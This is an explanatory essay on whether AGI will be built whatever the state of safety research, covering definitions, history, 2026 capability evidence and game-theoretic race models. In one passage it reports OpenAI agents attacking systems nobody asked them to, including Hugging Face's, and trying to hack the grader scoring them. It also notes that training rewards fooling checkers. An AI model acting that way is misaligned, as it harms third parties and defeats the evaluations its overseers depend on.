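# Will AGI arrive whatever the state of AI safety research?

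## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Many people who follow its development hold that somebody will build it whether or not anyone has worked out how to make it safe. This is the arrival claim. Its supporters usually give competition as the reason. They say that several companies want to be first, governments do not want a rival country to be first, and nobody has the authority to stop them all. People use the claim as a premise in arguments for quite different policies.

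The claim comes up in everyday discussion, as in *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a thread on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk. Amy, who introduced herself as a newcomer, asked why people could not simply decide against building AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. One member answered that everyone able and willing to build it would have to hold back, or someone would have to stop them with rules, monitoring and force. This member did not expect that to happen in time, and so put more hope in "plans where it goes well, rather than plans where it doesn't happen". Another was confident that governments could coordinate before a catastrophe. None of them called refusal impossible in principle. Other people assume the claim without arguing for it. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective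 Altruism Forum by someone who had just finished a twelve-week course on AI safety, describes AGI's arrival as "treated as axiomatic in certain circles".

In this debate, capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what its developers want. Safety research is technical work to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect and limit the harm when they do not. The first part of that work is called alignment research. A race is a contest in which arriving first is worth so much that each developer moves faster than it would alone.

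### What counts as arrival

The word "roughly" makes the definition of AGI imprecise, and writers have set very different thresholds. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. For his argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system with the right outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious or understands anything.

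The claim's meaning depends largely on which level of AI the speaker has in mind. Human-level AI could arrive gradually, and people could disagree for years over whether it was here. Superintelligence, or AI++, would require further progress, and Chalmers points out that something could interrupt progress before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. So a person can consistently believe that human-level AI is unavoidable and that superintelligence is preventable.

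The dates people give differ as widely as their thresholds. When Chalmers writes that AI will come "before long", he means within centuries, while one person who answered Amy thought developers would probably manage AGI by 2027. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay attacking the belief that superintelligence must come, proposes that believers attach a number of years to the word "inevitable", for example by calling AGI "5-inevitable" and superintelligence "10-inevitable". Without the number, people can easily go from a claim about what will have happened a million years from now to a conclusion about what companies should do this year.

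Being able to build a technology is also different from using it. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that people who obtain a capability will not necessarily use it in a particular way, or at all. "AGI has arrived" might mean that somebody knows how to build it, that somebody has built it, or that anyone can rent it by the hour. People who claim that AGI will arrive usually mean that somebody will build it.

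### Four readings

Even with the threshold and the date fixed, people who say that AGI will come regardless may be asserting any of four things.

- *The default reading:* someone will build AGI unless somebody deliberately prevents it.
- *The independence reading:* the pace of capabilities does not depend on progress in safety research.
- *The replaceability reading:* if one developer stops, others will build AGI at about the same time.
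- *The inevitability reading:* no feasible action by anyone would prevent AGI or delay it much.

Suppose that two American companies and one Chinese company are trying to build AGI, and are within a few months of one another. One of them will succeed if nobody intervenes, so the default reading is true. If one company closes its laboratory, the other two finish about when they would have anyway, so the replaceability reading is also true. Now suppose the two governments sign a treaty, inspect the data centres and shut down every training run above an agreed size, and nobody builds AGI. The inevitability reading was therefore false all along. The treaty doesn't refute the default reading, which makes an exception for deliberate prevention, or the replaceability reading, which is about one developer stopping while the rest carry on.

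If one of the three companies had a five-year lead and stopped, AGI would still arrive, but five years later. The default reading would still be true, but the replaceability reading would be false.

The independence reading can be true when another reading is false, and false when another is true. If safety research had no effect on the speed of capabilities progress, but AGI never appeared because the methods stopped improving or investors stopped funding them, independence would be true and the default reading false. If customers refused to buy systems that their makers could not control, each advance in safety would bring in money and hasten AGI by some months. Independence would then be false, but AGI could still be inevitable, because the inevitability reading rules out a long delay but not a speed-up.

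Inevitability is the strongest of the four readings. It implies replaceability, because if no feasible action would delay AGI much, then one company's withdrawal would not delay it much either. The other three readings do not imply inevitability. In the treaty example, the default and replaceability readings are both true, and independence could easily be true too, but AGI is not inevitable.

### How the idea developed

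The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, expected thinking machines early and looked forward to them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that machines able to set off an explosive development in science would exist by 1978. He added that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He wanted the world to end up with a single such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

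Three years later, Good (1965) published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the paper that most later writers cite. It opened by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection). He also didn't expect anyone to stop at the human level, because if a machine of ordinary intelligence was possible, doubling the cost would probably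 buy ultraintelligence.

Good held the default reading and welcomed it. He gave reasons to expect the machine and to want it, but none for thinking that people would be unable to refuse it. The twentieth century ended without one, which counts against his date, but his reasoning about machines that design machines did not depend on the date. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people who quote Good's remark about "the last invention that man need ever make" tend to leave off the end of the sentence, where Good adds that this holds only if the machine is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

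By the end of his life Good had moved from the default reading to something much closer to inevitability. In 1998, when he was 82, he wrote a short biographical note for an award ceremony. Nobody read it aloud there, but Barrat later got a copy from Good's former assistant. In the note Good suspects that the word "survival" in his famous opening should be "extinction". He now believes that people can't stop the machines from "taking over" because of rivalry between nations, which was absent from his 1965 reasoning. This is a claim about loss of control as well as arrival, and Good offers it as an opinion in a few playful sentences, without arguing for it.

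In 2010, Chalmers stated the default reading as an argument with premises. He describes two routes to human-level AI. On the first, the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and a close emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. On the second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He concludes from each that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters".

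Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He avoids defining it more broadly as anything that would prevent superintelligence, which would make his conclusion nearly empty. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, meaning that people may lose the wish to build AI or may actively prevent it by legal, financial or military means. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, although he also finds it "far from obvious" that there will be any and doubts that prevention could last forever. He says outright that nothing internal to the technology can settle the matter, and his arguments about what people will be able to do leave open what they will choose to do.

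In a footnote, Chalmers reports asking cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI because of its dangers. Their consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. This argument belongs under a different reading of the claim, replaceability, here applied to states. Chalmers adds that one might expect an arms race once governments grasp the stakes.

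Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already given a more general reason to doubt that prevention could work: when a workable technology promises large profits, stopping its development is "probably impossible". This is close to the inevitability reading, but Bostrom's next sentence limits it to a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. AGI may not be such a technology. *On Inevitability* estimates that the leading AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly.

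On Bostrom's account, people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of the rest. The advice makes sense only if people can change the pace of each kind separately, so for AI it presupposes something like the independence reading. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that having it early would help with other threats such as self-replicating nanotechnology. His later book *Superintelligence* restates the principle. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, presents the principle as a reason for slowing superintelligence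 down.

In 2009 Bostrom named the long-run idea the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected line of research so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom stresses that the conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might be too difficult for any amount of effort, or people might do science indefinitely without ever developing one particular technology.

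Applied to AGI, the conjecture supports only the claim that it will arrive eventually. Under the conjecture, funding and policy can affect how soon a capability arrives, and a delay of a century is possible. *On Inevitability* compares arguing from "eventually" to "now" with the reasoning of a man who thinks that since he will die someday, it may as well be today.

The best-known passage in AI safety on this claim is about the short run. It comes from *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about unaligned AI for more than two decades. He writes that people cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs (the chips used to train AI) are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and spreading. He says that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others will be able to, though he doesn't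 derive these numbers. As time passes, he argues, weaker and weaker actors with a smaller share of the world's computing power can do what only the leader could do before. In his view, a careful developer gains nothing by building only a weak, safe system, since Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example, may destroy the world six months later.

The argument here relies mainly on the replaceability reading, so whoever means to solve alignment has to do it before the technology spreads. Yudkowsky concludes that the first developers to have AGI must use it for some act drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. He adds that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this deadline, unless progress in chips and software came to "complete severe halts" everywhere in the world. That exception is very demanding, but Yudkowsky has not treated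 the passage as a reason to give up on it. *What if we just didn't build AGI* lists him among the people asking why the world does not simply refrain.

### What people conclude from it

People who accept the arrival claim have drawn three practical conclusions from it.

If AGI is coming on a schedule that safety researchers do not set, they need to have their methods ready before it comes, so safety research should start now. The default reading is enough to support this conclusion. Good reached it early. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested founding an association to deal with its dangers.

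A second group concludes that careful people should join the race. They reason that someone will lead it, and that it had better be a developer that takes the risks seriously. *On Inevitability* attributes this view to executives at AI companies, in a critic's paraphrase: "we need to build it first, and build it right". The argument relies on replaceability, since it assumes that a company that stays out changes who builds AGI but hardly affects when it is built.

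The third conclusion is that pauses are not worthwhile. A pause temporarily stops frontier development, the training of the most capable models. If others continue, the country or company that pauses loses its lead and AGI arrives anyway, perhaps from someone less careful. The officers and cadets at West Point reasoned this way about the American government before 2010, and *On Inevitability* attributes a similar view to national-security thinkers in 2026, who see a race against China that the United States has to win.

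## The case that AGI will be built whether or not it is safe

People who hold the arrival claim can set out their case as an argument with four premises:

1. AGI is feasible. People can build it with present methods, or with methods they will find by carrying on with the same research.
2. Many companies and governments stand to gain by building it.
3. A developer can make an AI system capable without understanding how it works or knowing how to align it.
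4. No existing authority is both able and willing to stop everyone who is trying.

Therefore someone will build AGI, whether or not anyone knows how to make it safe.

If AGI is feasible and profitable and nobody stops it, someone will eventually build it. The further claim that this will happen whether or not anyone knows how to make AGI safe depends on the premise that developers can make a system capable without understanding it. If they had to understand it first, AGI could only arrive along with some of the knowledge needed to control it.

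The argument also depends on timing. No authority can stop development today, but the argument requires that to still be true when AGI comes within reach. Assuming that politics will stay roughly as it is for two years is much safer than assuming it will for forty. Evidence about the speed of progress therefore bears on the whole argument as well as on whether AGI is feasible.

### Evidence that AGI is feasible

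Chalmers based his argument that AGI is feasible on facts about brains and evolution, which hold whatever technology people use. Supporters can now also point to the record of large language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

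Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

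log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower score means better prediction.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores on this measure on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress on it is the key to understanding how AI advances. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On Raschka's definition, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right next token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon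 as 2027.

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, all tested on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

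There are good reasons not to extend that line very far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the earlier rate was unusually low. A LessWrong member, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. If so, the steep fall is a one-off catch-up. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

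METR has also noticed that two broad indices of what models can do show no break in trend to match the one in the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how well they use long outputs. The sevenfold figure therefore describes one company's progress in one stage of training, and does not mean that AI is becoming useful seven times faster.

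The years when pretraining stalled are, if anything, better evidence that AGI is feasible than the years when it improved quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that from April 2024 the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster than before, although OpenAI's pretraining was almost at a standstill for much of that time. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, so developers made progress with one method while another stalled. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

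Building AI has also become cheaper, partly because researchers publish their methods and data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building models and a published collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Better text made training 12 times more efficient in computing power, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a forty-fourth of the computing power to get the same test results as in 2019. Larger models may not show the same gains. Anyone could use these improvements because they were published. Groups that start from the same published methods are also likely to find the next step independently, so progress does not depend on any one of them.

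### AI's share of AI research

Developers now use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to do part of the research. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The Chinese news outlet 虎嗅网 reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October (2026, *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速*).

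Neither number measures how much faster the research goes, since agents might be doing the easy parts while people remain the bottleneck. METR tried to measure the speed-up directly at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its team spent eleven weeks there, looked at internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic to be improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

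The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, leading companies hold useful secrets, and knowledge spreads less freely than the argument from published methods suggests.

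Still, the finding changed expert opinion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, compared the report with Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, roughly twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold already.

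The possible feedback between AI and AI research matters most to the claim that AGI will arrive whether or not it is safe. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress depends less on how many skilled people a company can hire, and governments have less time to change their minds.

### Limits of chips, energy and money

A shortage of resources could still stop progress toward AGI. An older forum post, *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, makes this case, although its author thought AGI almost inevitable. It suggests that the first AGI might need computing power and data that would take decades or even centuries to accumulate, and that halving funding could delay AGI from 2030 to 2060. Readers added that chips were approaching the physical minimum of energy per operation, and one thought that progress had already stalled in the 16 months since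 GPT-3.

AI progress did not stall, and money has so far been plentiful. Forecasters with strong records expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

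The objection about chips and energy is weaker than it was, but it still stands. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and Patel and Han's results show how much developers can gain from the same chips. But efficiency gains could run out, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. If AGI needs a hundred times more computing power than developers have now, its arrival date will depend on how fast people can build those factories and power stations.

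A shortage of that kind would delay AGI but probably not prevent it. A long collapse in investment is a more serious problem for the argument, because the default reading would be false if AGI never appeared for lack of money. The evidence from 2026 doesn't rule out such a collapse, though it looks less likely than it did when AI companies had little revenue.

### Forecasts, and whether AGI has a date

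Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) puts the forecast at 2028 or 2029. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, has for many years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%.

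The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower milestones. One is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expect this in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied an under 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report.

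People who run AI companies have an interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, because such forecasts attract investors and staff. Their recent forecasts have still been more accurate than that incentive would suggest. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, while almost everyone else expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). But 18 months is a short test, and informed people can also expect progress too early, as Good did when he predicted an ultraintelligent machine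 by 2000.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AGI is a single thing that arrives on a date. They think AI, like electricity or the internet, will have large effects on society only as people and organisations put it to use, which takes decades even if inventors improve the methods quickly.

Events since then have supported part of this. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, despite its results in mathematics. The forecasters have also split "AGI" into several milestones that could fall years apart, as one would expect if AGI were not a single event. There is less support for the idea that slow adoption will hold everything back. AI companies adopt their own systems at once, and a speed-up would matter most in their research.

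If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI will have no single arrival date, the arrival claim can be restated to say that, at each level of capability, someone will build systems that can do a given kind of work, whether or not anyone can make them safe. This changes the argument little but its practical meaning more, because a gradual arrival would give people many chances to notice trouble and respond, while a sudden one might give them none.

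### Who gains by building it

Revenue is the most obvious incentive to build AGI. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, according to Todd's figures. Better models bring in more money, which pays for the chips to train even better ones. Governments also have motives, including the fear that a rival will build AGI first.

Some developers also believe it would be wrong not to build AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology would deprive humanity of such benefits or leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Someone who believes this has a reason to build AI even if they expect no profit and think it is dangerous.

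Most companies could decide that AGI was too risky or too expensive, and the conclusion would still follow as long as one capable developer carried on.

### Capability without understanding

AI developers can build a working system without understanding it the way bridge engineers must understand loads and materials. Pachocki says modern AI's intelligence comes from training a system to predict a very large body of data, a process he describes as "much simpler and less interpretable" than ordinary software design. Other techniques mostly harness what this training produces. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the training procedure, and they can watch the loss fall, but they do not design the abilities that appear. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says nobody predicted which capabilities would emerge at which level of loss.

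Reinforcement learning also works by trial and error. If a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program runs, developers can reward success without knowing how the model achieved it. But the same procedure rewards a model that fools the checker.

In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack into the grader that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei believes that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He adds that less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at his own company.

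Other insiders and observers agree that safety methods have not caught up. One part of Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) is headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. However, METR's evaluators agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low, although they think those models may already have crossed a threshold meant as an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

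All this strongly supports the premise. Developers have made their systems much more capable while admitting that they don't know how to control the systems that may come next, so progress evidently doesn't require solving alignment first.

A gap between safety research and capabilities can't establish the independence reading, which is the stronger claim that safety research has no effect on the pace of capabilities. To test that claim, someone would have to compare how fast capabilities advance when there is more safety research and when there is less, and the gap doesn't provide that comparison. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so they may speed up development.

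Safety failures can also slow development. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. After the Hugging Face incident and the acceleration of 2026, he called for one. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. If companies kept that promise, the pace of capabilities would depend partly on progress in safety research, and the independence reading would be false.

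A promise to limit pretraining loss might constrain developers only weakly, because they could keep improving their systems by other means. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that capability at a constant pretraining loss still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of those models.

### The missing authority

Governments can close data centres on their own territory, but a government that wanted to stop AGI everywhere would need other governments to agree, or some way of forcing them. The premise that nobody can stop AGI therefore depends partly on whether governments are willing to act and partly on how far their power extends.

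The companies' leaders describe much the same problem. Senior people at two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, wanted to go slower, but both companies kept going. Amodei commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, which it can do alone. He says that common limits on the pace of progress require coordination across the industry, and that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support. A worldwide limit, he says, requires agreement with authoritarian states. Mowshowitz (2026), *An Alien Mind*, summarizes Pachocki's view that OpenAI should withhold further scaling when necessary but cannot solve the problem by itself. OpenAI published its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays on the day that Pachocki called for an industry slowdown.

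This is good evidence that no authority was stopping AGI in late 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028, because governments have mostly not tried to stop it. An incident worse than the one at Hugging Face could change what voters and officials are willing to do, and the companies' own requests for coordination make it easier for a government to act.

The four premises therefore establish the default reading, barring an economic collapse or an unexpected technical barrier. They only partly support the independence reading, by showing that capabilities can advance without a solution to alignment. They leave the replaceability reading open, because they show that many developers want AGI but not how far the others are behind the leader.

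Getting from the default reading to inevitability requires assuming that no authority will become able and willing to stop AGI, or delay it much, before someone builds it, and that no feasible action could create such an authority. Short forecasts make this assumption easier to believe but do not prove it. Lifland and colleagues accept the default reading without this assumption. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they urge the industry to pause and governments to negotiate an international agreement.

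## How competition pushes developers to go faster and take less care

Amodei and Pachocki both argued in 2026 for a slower pace, while their companies kept training stronger models. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation. In a race model, a researcher specifies who is competing, what each competitor can do, and how much each gains or loses from every outcome. The researcher then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than necessary. For example, two companies may both skimp on testing because each would fall behind if it tested more than the other, although both would prefer that everyone test thoroughly.

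### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model, still cited in papers on AI races, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

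A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below s − D. It compares two payoffs:

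- If it undercuts the leader, it wins and succeeds with a probability just under s − D, so its payoff is about s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the trailing team gets s(1 − e).

Undercutting is worthwhile when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader would like to be safer than D/e but would then lose the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

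Suppose D is 0.3. If enmity (e) is at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and there is no risk. When e is 0.5, a leader who chose a safety level of 0.8 would lose, because the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the trailing team, compared with 0.4 for stepping aside. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, undercutting and stepping aside are both worth 0.3 to the trailing team, so it has no reason to undercut. The trailing team never wins in this model, but the leader still takes risks to keep it from undercutting.

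Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when nature deals each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. For a maximum of 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
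| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find in 2013 that information about rivals can make an AI race more dangerous. In their model, teams that know nothing about where anyone stands all choose the same moderate level of safety, while a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. They thought that real AI researchers were effectively in the first situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies can now test one another's released systems, which puts them closer to the second, although they still know little about the systems their rivals keep in-house.

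### Racing when the prize isn't worth the risk

In that model, teams can choose how much care to take, but they can't choose not to build AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) asks whether firms would still race if they expected AGI to do them more harm than good. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

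They also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

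A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm 100. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and would leave AGI alone. But if a rival is going to build it in any case, staying out is worth −20. Joining, with an even chance of winning, is worth 0.8 × 5 − 20 = −16. The firm joins a race that it wishes did not exist. (The example assumes that joining does not raise the risk. If it raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about four percentage points, the firm would do better to stay out.)

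Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends this reasoning and concludes that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe would not deter the competitors. Tan's players, which could be companies or states, choose when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes nearly everything. With the numbers above, deploying first is worth −12 and deploying second is worth −20, a difference of 8. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −192 and −200, but the difference would still be 8 because both payoffs include the same harm. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

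The cancellation depends on which options the players compare. If neither player deploys, there is no catastrophe, and in the example both get 0, far better than −12. Tan leaves this option out because in his model the race has already begun and each player assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the stage before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

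Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow anyone down, because the winner would still take all. This assumes that governments and voters would not respond. New laws or inspections would change the payoffs, and the prediction would no longer hold.

### When danger makes rivals slow down

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), reaches less gloomy results by assuming that firms can watch each other and respond. It starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh ask what makes such coordination hard.

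Two firms develop a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, and it disappears once both have stopped. Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profits from further development against the added risk of losing everything. If another month of development would raise profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of disaster, the firm wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

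If both firms are rational, know this about each other, and see immediately when the other stops, they do not race past the point where danger outweighs profit. Each can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on.

Two competing firms can fail to stop in time if each sees the other's choice only after a delay. Each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If it is short enough, they always stop eventually, but they overshoot by an amount that depends on the delay.

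Distrust has a similar effect. When each firm thinks it fairly likely that its rival would never stop, the only equilibrium is a race to disaster. With more trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and with a lot of trust, two rational firms will almost certainly not race forever. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because it also gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop first.

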